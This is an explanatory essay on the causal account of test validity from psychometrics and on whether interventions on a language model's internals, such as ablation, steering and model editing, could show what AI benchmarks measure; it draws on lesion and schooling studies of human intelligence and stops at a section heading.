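# The causal account of test validity and interventions on the internals of AI models

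## What are constructs, benchmarks and interventions on a model's internals?

In the plainest sense, a test is valid if it measures what its makers want it to measure. Psychologists and educational researchers have disagreed for decades about what this takes. The disagreement now matters in AI research too, because developers describe large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a text) in words from human testing, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". In 2004, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden of the University of Amsterdam proposed one answer, the causal account, which holds that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. Researchers can change almost any internal part of an AI model and then run the same test again, which they can't do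 with a person. Such experiments might show what causes a model's scores.

Llama-3-70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, scored 81.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that test multi-step and algorithmic reasoning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) contrasts this score with the trouble that models with similar results had on tasks in small invented languages. The paper favours the explanation that at least some established benchmarks do not measure what people take them to measure. The score alone therefore does not show whether reasoning or something else produced it.

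A model can also reach a correct answer without reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe memorisation, in which a model reproduces text from its training, and what they call comprehension, meaning learned associations that survive rewording but involve no step-by-step search. One of their examples, from the large multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, asks which fallacy consists in treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has met the term "appeal to ignorance" can retrieve it, but a person who had never met the term could hardly work it out. They also suggest that the route may depend on training. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may complete a familiar pattern. If they are right, the same benchmark could measure reasoning in one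 model and familiarity in another.

### Attributes, constructs, capabilities and benchmarks

An attribute is the property that a test's makers want to measure. The test-taker is taken to have it whether or not anyone tests for it, just as a person has a height before anyone measures it. A construct is the theoretical concept that researchers use to refer to a supposed attribute. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as "some postulated attribute of people". A postulated attribute may not exist. Chemists once had a construct, phlogiston, and a detailed theory about it, but there was no such substance. "Reasoning", when applied to a language model, is a construct, and the model may or may not have an attribute that corresponds to it.

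Capability, a looser word, means what a model can do, as researchers infer it from performance across tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists reasoning among the areas in which the company's new models have improved, which is most naturally read as a claim about capability. Someone who makes such a claim expects the models to do better on further problems, but need not have a view about what inside them causes the improvement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. The causal account requires a further step, from the capability to an attribute that produces it.

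A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. For the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact agreement with the answer key. The paper reviews 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences, 18.5% of which targeted reasoning. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured its phenomenon.

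Without a theory of reasoning, a score supports a fairly modest conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) set out the conditions for it in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. The score is an average over the items in an evaluation set. It is a good estimate of how the model would do on further items from the same distribution if the items are independent of the model (for instance, its developers did not train it on them), are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. This is useful, but it only supports an inference from word problems to more word problems. A conclusion about reasoning requires additional assumptions, and the accounts of validity differ over what those should be.

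### Latent variables

Psychometricians, the specialists in psychological measurement, usually connect scores to constructs by way of a latent variable, an unobserved variable in a statistical model that accounts for the correlations among observed scores. The simplest version has one latent variable, or factor, behind several tests:

xⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ

Here xⱼ is a test-taker's score on test j, counted from the average, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the test-taker's position on the latent variable. The loading λⱼ is the strength of the connection between the two, and εⱼ is error, everything that affects this one test and not the others. If a test has a loading of 0.8, test-takers who stand one unit higher on η score 0.8 points higher on it on average. Nobody can observe η, so nobody can check the equation for a single test. What researchers can check is how the scores on several tests go together,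 because the model also includes an assumption of local independence. Among test-takers with the same η, the scores are statistically independent:

P(x₁, …, xₖ | η) = P(x₁ | η) × … × P(xₖ | η)

Suppose that, across a hundred models, those that score well in logic also tend to score well in mathematics. If one factor, η, accounts for this correlation, then among models with the same η, the logic score should not help predict the mathematics score.

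A factor model can fit the data well even if the attribute it is meant to represent takes a different form or doesn't exist. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden gave reasons for this in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* in 2003, a year before they published the causal account. They cite a demonstration in which people toss several coins and each toss is treated as the answer to a test item. The results agree perfectly with the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for right-or-wrong answers, although nobody supposes that people differ in an ability to toss heads. They also point out that a model with five continuous factors produces the same means, variances and covariances as a model that sorts people into six types. On that evidence, the "Big Five" dimensions of personality could just as well be six types of person.

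Reflective and formative models also differ in the direction of the relation between a variable and its indicators (the observed scores or answers). In a reflective model, the indicators vary because the latent variable varies. Borsboom and colleagues use the example of dominance. Dominant people are more inclined than submissive people to agree that they would make good military leaders, and on the reflective reading their dominance leads to that answer. In a formative model, the indicators make up the variable. A researcher might measure socioeconomic status by combining income, education and neighbourhood. When someone gets a raise, their status changes because their income did, and the procedure does not require status to exist apart from the items combined.

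The causal account makes sense only for reflective measurement models, in which the attribute causes the scores. An average over twenty reasoning benchmarks may be a useful index, and may even predict a good deal, without causing any of those scores. This matters for AI because Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks in their review treated the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities, while 36.5% treated it as a single whole. A composite is not automatically formative, since each sub-ability could be a real attribute with its own effects. But the causal question must then be asked about each sub-ability separately, and the composite's name may refer only to their sum.

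### Two rivals to the causal account

Cronbach and Meehl held what philosophers now call the nomological account. A construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawlike relations, which connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things. Validating a test means checking whether its scores show the relations that the network predicts. In their example, students' test scores correlate .50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness, and hardly at all with social class. If the current theory of anxiety fits this pattern, the investigator may take the test to measure proneness to anxiety. The investigator adopts the construct because the network holds up, but can never prove that the construct is correct.

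On the inferential account, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of test scores, not to the test itself. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on scores. The evidence includes the social consequences of testing. The same test can therefore be fit for one use but not another. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) makes this idea more practical. The tester states the chain of inferences from test performance to a conclusion or decision, along with the assumptions behind each inference, then looks for evidence for and against those assumptions.

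Messick also supplied two terms that are useful whichever account one prefers. A test suffers from construct underrepresentation if it leaves out important parts of the construct. It suffers from construct-irrelevant variance if something other than the construct also affects the scores, for example when some pupils taking a reading test already know the passage. Much the same problem arises when a model's training data included the benchmark's questions.

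Researchers disagree about how far these accounts conflict. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, since causal accounts are about what validity is and argument-based accounts are about how researchers can justify a claim to it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends the nomological account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. A defender of the causal account could reply by pointing to parts of the model that produce the behaviour. Freiesleben considers this reply but thinks the mechanisms found so far, for operations such as addition, are too narrow to support it.

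### The parts of a transformer and how researchers change them

Assessing that reply requires some knowledge of how LLMs work. Most are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to every vector. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the vector for "she" can include information about a woman named in an earlier sentence. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network) then process each position separately. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

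Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. A large model has many billions of them. Activations are the numbers that the model computes for a particular input. A component is any part that researchers can alter separately, such as an attention head, a layer, a set of weights, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a pattern across the numbers in a vector of activations, and the pattern can be present more or less strongly.

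A model uses the same number of layers in every pass, however hard the problem. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search whose length depends on the problem, and they argue that a single pass is badly suited to it. On their definition, reasoning of any length has to run through the text that the model writes before its answer. Other definitions would allow more reasoning within a single pass. Anyone who plans to intervene on "reasoning" has to decide first whether to look for it in one pass or across hundreds, and that decision depends largely on the definition they choose.

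Researchers can change such a model in several ways. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for example by setting the output of an attention head to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with one from another run, typically on a different prompt. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Researchers usually apply these three methods while the model is running, and the model goes back to normal when they stop. Model editing changes the weights so that the model gives a different answer about a particular fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Unlearning trains or alters a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and can change many weights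 at once.

After any of these changes, researchers can rerun the same benchmark and see whether the score has changed. On the causal account, Llama's 81.3% measures reasoning only if the model has such an attribute and differences in that attribute cause differences in the score. Interventions on a model's internals could supply the causal evidence that validity requires if a change to heads, activations or weights can count as a change in reasoning or knowledge, and not merely in something else that affects the score.

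## What makes a test valid on the causal account?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores. A test cannot measure an attribute that does not exist. If the attribute exists but does not affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing at all. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, since temperature is real and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand.

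Borsboom expected many readers to find the causal account obvious, but it conflicts with most of what validity theorists had written in the preceding decades. The differences affect what can count as evidence that a test is valid.

### Validity and validation

In an essay on validity and truth, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate the question of what it means for a test to be valid from the questions of how anyone could know that it is, how researchers should investigate it, and when it is right to use the scores. People tend to confuse these questions when they discuss validity, and the causal account is an answer only to the first. Validity is a property of the test, and validation is the activity of finding out whether the test has it. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, compares this distinction to the difference between a true belief and a justified one. If differences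 in reasoning cause differences in models' scores on a benchmark, the benchmark is valid for reasoning now, even if nobody has good evidence of it for another ten years. Researchers can also have strong evidence that a test is valid and still be wrong.

Messick treated validity as a judgement about how well evidence supports an interpretation. On the causal account, this describes validation rather than validity. Borsboom keeps evidence out of the definition of validity because successful measurement has no common method. People measure length, temperature, blood pressure and intelligence with very different procedures, which they defend on very different grounds. These procedures share only the assumption that the attribute helps to determine the reading somewhere in the chain of events that leads to it.

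The inferential account attaches validity to interpretations partly because a test is an instrument, and calling an instrument valid seems as odd as calling it true. Borsboom answered with an invented example, the "number test", whose only item asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. Suppose a researcher interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for this is excellent, since the scores don't correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. So the interpretation is valid even though the test isn't.

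A defender of the inferential account can reply that Messick and Kane never had such interpretations in mind. Borsboom answers that only one kind of interpretation matters for measurement, "test X measures attribute Y". That interpretation is right if the sentence is true, and its truth depends on the test and the attribute. This seems correct for measurement, but it leaves out other claims that testers care about, such as the claim that applicants with high scores will do well in a job. Kane's approach has room for those.

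### Why a network of relations is not enough

Borsboom pictures the nomological account as two diagrams. The upper diagram shows the relations a theory predicts among constructs, and the lower shows the correlations researchers find among tests. Suppose the theory links higher intelligence to more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, and IQ scores correlate .5 with a knowledge test and −.4 with months spent in prison. The diagrams match, so on this account the IQ test has construct validity. But they could match even if intelligence did not exist. Read strictly, the account would allow a test to measure people's attitude towards nuclear energy even if attitudes did not exist.

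This rests on a distinction between meaning and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning, but both refer to the planet Venus. A nomological network gives a construct a meaning by describing it. Intelligence, for example, is described as whatever has certain relations to knowledge, crime and so on. Such a description must be very detailed to single out one attribute. Some theories in physics may be detailed enough, but psychology has nothing comparable. Many things besides intelligence, perhaps years of schooling or parents' wealth, could be associated with more knowledge and less crime, so the description does not determine which of them the test measures.

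Borsboom adds that the requirement reverses the order of research. People can reasonably suspect that IQ tests measure intelligence before they have any network, and lawlike relations are more likely to come out of research than to precede it. Supporters of construct validity had already relaxed the requirement. In a comment printed with Borsboom's *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006), Kane describes how loose collections of relationships replaced the tight networks of 1955, and concedes that for a general construct such a collection can be vast and ill-defined.

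Even if the network no longer defines what a test measures, it can still supply evidence. Borsboom accepts that a mismatch between predicted and observed correlations means something is wrong somewhere, and that a match gives the theory some support. But if no description fixes what "intelligence" refers to, something else must, and this is a difficulty for the causal account. People could point to samples of water and leave it to chemists to find out what they consisted of. People can also point to performances of reasoning, but several attributes might lie behind them, and the two conditions do not settle which one the word refers to. Freiesleben prefers nomological networks in AI research because of a related doubt about whether language models have any such inner attribute.

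### Why a correlation is not enough

Height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Borsboom uses this example against the older idea that a test is valid to the extent that it correlates with what it is supposed to measure. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford drew the natural conclusion from that idea, that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. In the social sciences almost everything correlates a little with everything else, so on this view almost every test would be slightly valid for almost everything.

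On the causal account, even a perfect correlation between a test's scores and an attribute does not make the test valid. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning that reach an observer rise and fall together because both depend on how severe the discharge is and how far away it happens. Someone who records the thunder can infer a good deal about the brightness without measuring it. Benchmarks could easily be related in the same way. A vocabulary test and a logic test might rank a hundred language models in nearly the same order only because larger models do better at both. The vocabulary scores would then predict the logic scores without measuring logical ability.

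Correlations also depend on how much the attribute varies in a group. Borsboom imagines a set of rods that all have exactly the same length. Readings from a metre stick cannot correlate with length in this set, because there is no variation for them to correlate with, and yet the stick measures length perfectly well. A simple model makes the point more general:

M = βX + E

Here M is the score, X is the attribute, and β is the difference in score that a one-unit difference in X causes. E is everything else that affects the score, and in this example it is unrelated to X. The squared correlation between attribute and score is then

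r² = β²σ²ₓ / (β²σ²ₓ + σ²ₑ)

where σₓ and σₑ are the standard deviations of X and E, which express how widely each is spread. Let β be 1 and σₑ be 5. In a varied group with σₓ = 15, the correlation is .95. In a more uniform group with σₓ = 5, it falls to .71, and as σₓ approaches zero the correlation does too. The test has not changed, and β is still 1. The causal account is about β, or more exactly about whether differences in the attribute cause differences in scores, which is a weaker claim than that the attribute causes each individual score. If the leading AI models all had about the same reasoning ability, a benchmark that was valid for reasoning would correlate poorly with reasoning among them.

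### Whether a test measures and how well it measures

Variations in the attribute either produce variations in the scores or they don't, so on the causal account validity does not come in degrees. Borsboom treats most other virtues of a good test as part of a separate question, how well the test measures the attribute, which makes sense only if the test measures it at all.

On the causal account, a test can be valid even if its reliability is low. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that does not come from random error. In classical test theory, the standard textbook theory of test scores, a test's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of .49 cannot correlate above .70 with anything. This would limit the test's validity if validity were a correlation, but on the causal account it limits only the test's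 usefulness for prediction. A bathroom scale that jumps by five kilos from one reading to the next is a bad scale, but it is still a valid measure of weight because its readings respond to weight.

Borsboom also doubts that anyone could rank tests by degree of validity. Suppose that intelligence accounts for more of the variance in one IQ test than in another, but the first test is biased against women and the second is merely noisier. There is no obvious way to weigh bias against noise and decide which test is "more valid".

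A test may be valid for several attributes at once. A gardener could measure the genetic quality of seeds by the height of the grass that grows from them. If the gardener has just mown half the lawn, the height also depends on the mowing, and Borsboom accepts that the test is then valid for the presence of lawnmowers too. An IQ test may likewise be valid for intelligence, dyslexia, motivation and reading ability. Researchers who want to measure only one of these have to choose a population in which the others do not vary, or find a way to block their effects.

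On the causal account, an AI benchmark whose questions had leaked into some models' training data could be valid both for reasoning and for exposure to the questions. Someone who knew it was valid for reasoning would still not know how much of the gap between two models' scores was due to reasoning.

### Indexes and averaged benchmark scores

A formative composite such as socioeconomic status fails the causal condition because it is calculated from its indicators and cannot also cause them. Borsboom suggests calling this calculation indexing instead of measurement. The choice of indicators is then a matter of convention and usefulness. One can still ask whether each indicator is valid, for example whether a question about annual income measures annual income.

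In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom accuses personality researchers of mistaking an index for a cause. They ran principal components analysis on large sets of questionnaire scores, found five components, and described them as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. But a principal component is only a weighted sum of the scores, so it can't have caused them. A causal claim requires at least a reflective model. When McCrae and colleagues tested one in 1996, the five-factor model did not fit the data, and they concluded that the fitting technique was at fault.

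Much the same applies to a single score that averages a model's results on ten benchmarks. If the publisher doubles the weight on coding, some models move up in the ranking and others move down, although the models have not changed. Nobody can say which weights are correct unless the average estimates something beyond its parts.

If a single attribute affects all ten benchmark scores, their average can serve as a rough estimate of that attribute, because errors peculiar to each benchmark partly cancel out. The publisher would have to argue that one attribute does affect all ten, since unrelated numbers can also be averaged. Without that argument, we can use the causal account to ask whether each benchmark is valid, but not whether the average is.

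Some methodologists view composites more favourably. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *Notes on Measurement Theory for Causal-Formative Indicators*, continue to defend indicators that determine a construct instead of reflecting it. VanderWeele (2020), in *Causal inference and constructed measures*, proposes a causal interpretation of the associations between composite measures and later outcomes, intended for both reflective and formative models. An averaged benchmark score could therefore be used in causal research, such as a study of how AI affects employment, even if it measured no single attribute.

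### How an attribute produces answers

For Borsboom and colleagues, the most important practical consequence is that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. For example, knowing that heat makes mercury expand helps much more in establishing that a thermometer is valid than a table of correlations between its readings and ice cream sales.

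The Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998, shows what can happen when researchers lack this kind of knowledge. People sort faces and words as fast as they can. In some rounds they use the same response for white faces and positive words, and in others for white faces and negative words. Researchers treat the difference in speed between these rounds as a sign of an implicit racial preference. Borsboom points out that the original paper contained no model of how a preference would produce the difference. More than 420 papers had cited it by 2006, but a detailed psychometric analysis appeared only that year, and it suggested that the scoring was quite problematic.

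Research on cognitive development has come closer to the ideal, and Borsboom cites work by Jansen and van der Maas as a promising example. In one task they studied, a child sees weights at various distances along the two arms of a balance scale and predicts which side will go down. Some children compare only the weights. Others also consider distance, at first only when the weights are equal. Each rule produces its own pattern of right and wrong answers. When one side has more weight and the other has its weights further out, a child who looks only at the weights will be right whenever the heavier side goes down. An older child who knows that distance matters, but not how to combine it with weight, may have to guess.

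Here the researchers have a hypothesis about what the attribute is (the rule that the child uses), what form it takes (a few distinct types instead of a continuous scale) and how it leads to each answer. A count of correct answers would hide most of this. A comparable theory for an AI benchmark would describe how a model that reasons gets from question to answer, and how this differs from what happens in a model that has memorised. Experiments on the components of a neural network look well suited to the causal account because researchers can interfere with the network at any stage between input and output.

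### Is causal knowledge too much to ask?

Kane accepts that a latent attribute can cause test performance, so long as the tester can justify the claim. Kane's main objection, in a comment on Borsboom, is that researchers can specify how an attribute has its effects only once they have a good theory, which usually comes late in their work. Until then, testers have to work from a general idea of the attribute and a sample of tasks that seem relevant. A latent variable model doesn't solve this problem, Kane argues, because the scale it yields takes its meaning from those tasks. Physicists worked in a similar way for a long time. A metal bar in Paris once defined the metre, and this was adequate for most purposes well before there was a modern theory of space and time.

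Borsboom concedes in a rejoinder that researchers need room for provisional definitions. But if everyone agrees that measurement needs stronger theory, psychometricians should help develop it rather than settle for fitting improvised models to improvised tests. A supporter of the causal account can also point out that how hard a claim is to establish doesn't affect what it means. This defends the definition, but Kane is still right that it creates a practical problem, because researchers who adopt it may go for years without being able to say whether any of their tests is valid.

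Psychological causes may also be too entangled for the two conditions to be of much use. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) takes a causal approach to the puzzle of why measurements of emotions and intelligence remain in wide use although critics have attacked psychological measurement throughout its history. An answer on a mood questionnaire may depend on the mood itself, memory, motivation and the wording of the question, and some of these affect one another. A change in the score would then rarely have only one possible explanation.

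One can reply that this makes validation harder but does not change whether the test is valid, since an attribute can affect scores even in a very tangled system. The reply works only if the system contains a distinct attribute. If "mood" is a loose name for a dozen interacting states that never vary as a unit, the test fails the first condition, and better evidence about causes would not make it valid.

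### Do the accounts of validity conflict?

In 2019, Stone defended construct validity, defining a measure as having it if researchers are sufficiently justified in believing that the measure tracks the construct. Larroulet Philippi replies that this defines validation rather than validity. A justified belief that a measure tracks a construct could still be false, and Stone's definition assumes that there is a fact about whether it does. Someone could accept Stone's view of when researchers may trust a test and also accept the causal account of what makes the test valid.

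Borsboom had already made a similar point in *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, a reply to the validity theorist Paul Newton that distinguishes two meanings of "validity". In the first, validity is a factual matter of whether a test measures what it purports to measure. In the second, it is an evaluation of how far someone can justify an interpretation of a score, even one that doesn't involve measurement. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about which of these two legitimate questions the word should refer to.

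Hood, whose 2009 discussion Larroulet Philippi cites, reduces the conflict a little further by pointing out that the causal definition doesn't by itself commit anyone to the existence of psychological attributes. People take on that commitment only when they add that a particular test is valid. A sceptic about intelligence can accept the definition and conclude that no intelligence test is valid. The remaining dispute is over whether calling a test valid amounts to claiming that the attribute exists. Borsboom thinks it does, but a strict follower of the nomological account can deny it.

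### Is the causal condition too weak?

The 2004 definition leaves open how much of the variation in the attribute must affect the scores, and how much of the variation in the scores must come from the attribute. Larroulet Philippi considers two extreme readings. On the strict reading, all variations in the attribute must cause variations in the scores, and nothing else may cause them. Even the best intelligence test would fail this standard, because it has a finite number of questions and because motivation and mood also influence the results. On the lenient reading, some variations in the attribute must cause some of the variation in the scores.

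The lenient reading is the more plausible interpretation of Borsboom and colleagues, but it counts too many tests as valid. Suppose that, in some economies, intelligence slightly raises people's earnings, and higher earnings lead people to travel more for pleasure. Then intelligence has a small effect on leisure travel, so on this reading a survey of people's holidays is a valid intelligence test.

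Borsboom and colleagues could accept this result and call the survey a valid but very poor test. Larroulet Philippi sees little benefit in a concept that separates valid but useless instruments from other useless ones. Such a concept could also mislead, since people ordinarily call a test valid to approve its use. As Hood observed, many critics who call mental tests invalid mean that the tests are biased or that people draw unwarranted conclusions from them. On the causal account, those critics would have to call the tests biased but valid.

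Different uses require different things of a test, so a threshold between the extremes would not solve the problem. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has seventeen questions, some about sleep. Under suitable conditions, it may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than in another. But in a drug trial, a pill that improved sleep but not depression could lower patients' scores and be mistaken for an antidepressant. Larroulet Philippi concludes that an instrument is valid or invalid only for a particular purpose.

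A causal account has to allow for the circumstances in which a test is used. A mercury thermometer stops responding to temperature when the mercury freezes, and an intelligence test doesn't measure the intelligence of someone who can't read it. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, keep Borsboom's causal concept and its restriction to measurement, but separate a test's validity potential from its realised validity. This kind of distinction lets us say that a mercury thermometer is a sound instrument for measuring temperature, even though its reading is worthless when the mercury has frozen.

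Neither this distinction nor the lenient reading settles how strongly the attribute has to affect the score, which matters for experiments on AI models. Suppose researchers weakened only a model's reasoning, and its score on a benchmark dropped from 81% to 80%. The benchmark would meet the causal condition. But to use it to compare the reasoning of two models, researchers would still need to know how large that effect was compared with the effects of memorised answers, question format and anything else that affects the score.

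## Can researchers intervene on abilities in people?

Nobody can weaken a person's reasoning, leave everything else about them unchanged, and then give them the same test again. Psychologists may still be able to get the evidence the causal account demands, because strokes and tumours change people's abilities, and extra years of school may too. Researchers have studied how these affect test scores, but it is hard to show that they changed the attribute the test is supposed to measure.

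### Does a causal claim need experimental control?

Borsboom took up this question when comparing latent variable models with conjoint measurement, a theory of measurement that makes much heavier demands on the experimenter. To apply it to a test, researchers must vary both the items' difficulty and the person's ability, and show that a change in one can cancel out a change in the other. Researchers can make an item harder fairly easily, but changing someone's ability by a chosen amount is difficult.

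Borsboom agrees that such control would be the strongest possible evidence of validity. Suppose Mr Brown has a .90 probability of saying that he views the United Nations favourably. A researcher with full control over his attitude would know exactly how much to change it to raise that probability to .92. Psychologists are far from having this control, and a statistical model that fits the answers well doesn't bring them much closer.

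An ability can cause differences in test scores even if researchers cannot change it, just as the moon's mass affects the tides although nobody can change that mass. Some theories hold that general intelligence is stable or even unchangeable. If one of them is right, no experiment could raise or lower a person's intelligence, but differences in intelligence between people could still produce differences in their scores.

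This reply is harder to defend if causation is defined by intervention. Eronen adopts an account on which X causes Y only if Y would change under a suitable intervention on X. There must be some coherent idea of how X could be different, even if nobody carries out the intervention. Someone who believes that intelligence can't be changed therefore has to say what it would mean for a person to have had more of it, perhaps through different genes or a different early childhood.

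### Brain damage

Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, looked for brain areas where damage is associated with low g, the general factor behind the positive correlations among mental tests. They studied 241 neurological patients to whom the University of Iowa had given standard intelligence tests over about two decades. According to MindBlog's *Lesion mapping of our brain's general intelligence system* (2010), low g was associated with damage to a limited network in the frontal and parietal cortex, including the frontal pole and the white matter that connects distant regions. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, noted in a Caltech press release that general intelligence could have depended on how the whole brain works rather than on particular areas.

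Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple-demand system not the language system*, made a more selective comparison. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is of little use. The multiple-demand system is a set of frontal and parietal regions that respond during many kinds of task. Among 80 patients, damage to this system predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language system did not. For verbal fluency, the pattern was reversed. This is close to a double dissociation, in which two kinds of damage impair different abilities, and is harder to explain as a general effect of brain injury.

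*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, reported conflicting results. It tested 227 patients, each with damage on one side of the brain, and 165 healthy people on twelve puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the figure that completes a pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and damage on the right had a greater effect than damage on the left. Damage to the multiple-demand system made no difference. That comparison included 153 patients with such damage and only 23 without it, so it could have missed a moderate effect, although the extent of the damage didn't predict scores either.

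*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, August 2026) provides another map, based on 473 patients in the Iowa registry and a battery of 23 tests. It uses a bifactor model, in which each test depends on g and also on a narrower ability, such as language or memory, that is uncorrelated with g. Low g was associated mainly with damage on the left side of the brain, around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes and in the white matter. Separating out g also reduced the overlap between the maps for the narrower abilities. A lesion that appears to impair memory may therefore do so partly by lowering g.

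The choice of tests probably accounts for some of the disagreement. The Iowa battery includes naming objects and repeating sentences, which rely heavily on the left hemisphere, while Raven's puzzles involve no words. Cipolotti and colleagues object that several parts of the Wechsler scales, the intelligence tests behind much of the earlier work, reward knowledge instead of fluid intelligence. But a validity study is meant to find out which tests measure which ability, and researchers can't use a lesion map to settle that if they had to assume an answer to draw the map.

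Lesions also make poor experiments. Researchers can't assign them at random, and they rarely have a test score from before the injury, so Cipolotti and colleagues had to estimate their patients' earlier level from a reading test. Stroke damage follows the blood supply, so it tends to destroy neighbouring regions together even if they have different functions. Lesions seldom change only one ability. The frontal patients in this study averaged 11.5 words on a fluency task, compared with 17.2 for healthy people, and had more trouble suppressing obvious answers on another task. Cipolotti and colleagues regard both tasks as drawing on processes other than fluid intelligence. The injuries had evidently affected those processes too, and any of them might have contributed to the lower scores on Raven's puzzles.

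### Extra years of school

Governments have sometimes changed how long people stay in school in ways that resemble an experiment. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Brinch and Galloway used the test results of more than 100,000 men entering military service to estimate that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points. *How much does education improve intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 142 effect sizes from more than 600,000 people, found a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points per extra year of schooling and reported gains in every broad category of ability.

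School might have produced these gains by raising g, which would raise every score that depends on it, or by teaching vocabulary, arithmetic and ways of remembering a story, each of which helps with only some tests. Gains across many tests are compatible with both explanations.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, found a way to tell them apart. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 in a national survey of Scottish children. At about 70 they took ten tests, including the one from their childhood, and reported how many years they had spent in education. In simplified form, the models that Ritchie and colleagues compared consist of two equations:

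g = αE + γI + ζ

xⱼ = λⱼg + δⱼE + εⱼ

E is years of education, I is the score at age 11, and xⱼ is the score on test j at age 70. As before, λⱼ is the loading, and ζ and εⱼ cover everything else. α is the effect of education on g, and δⱼ is its direct effect on test j, so its total effect on the test is αλⱼ + δⱼ.

If education works only through g, every δⱼ is zero and the gains are proportional to the loadings. If α is .15, for example, a test with a loading of .8 gains .12 per unit of education, and a test with a loading of .4 gains .06. If education acts only on particular skills, α is zero and the gains can follow any pattern.

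In Model A, schooling affected test scores only through g. Model B added direct paths from schooling to two tests, one of memory for stories and one of speed at matching digits to symbols. Model C had no path from schooling to g but had direct paths to seven of the ten tests. Ritchie and colleagues compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which falls as fit improves and rises with each added path, so lower values are better. It was 53,515 for Model A, 53,506 for Model B and 53,496 for Model C, so the model in which schooling had no effect on g did best.

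The three tests without a direct path involved repeating digits backwards, putting letters and numbers in order, and remembering sequences of locations. All three depend on g, so if schooling had raised g, scores on them should have gone up too, but Model C fitted about as well without any effect of education on them. The equations still allow g to have risen, with negative values of δⱼ cancelling the gain on these tests, but this isn't very plausible. School would have to make people more intelligent while impairing exactly the skills needed for these three tests, by just enough to hide the improvement.

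The result is less certain than the ranking suggests. All three models fitted the data well, and when a further analysis adjusted every later score for the score at age 11, Model C beat Model B by less than two points. Nobody had assigned these people to longer or shorter schooling, and most had a similar number of years of it. Nearly sixty years passed between the two rounds of testing, and Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that school might have raised g temporarily, with the effect fading before the second round.

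If Model C is right, schooling raised IQ scores without changing g, the attribute that many researchers take those scores to measure. IQ tests could still be valid for g on the causal account, which allows other things to affect the scores too. But the schooling studies would not be evidence that the tests are valid if g did not change. Researchers can use the same method whenever something raises scores on several tests at once. They can check whether the gains follow the loadings, as they should if the change went through the latent variable.

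### Why psychological interventions are hard to aim

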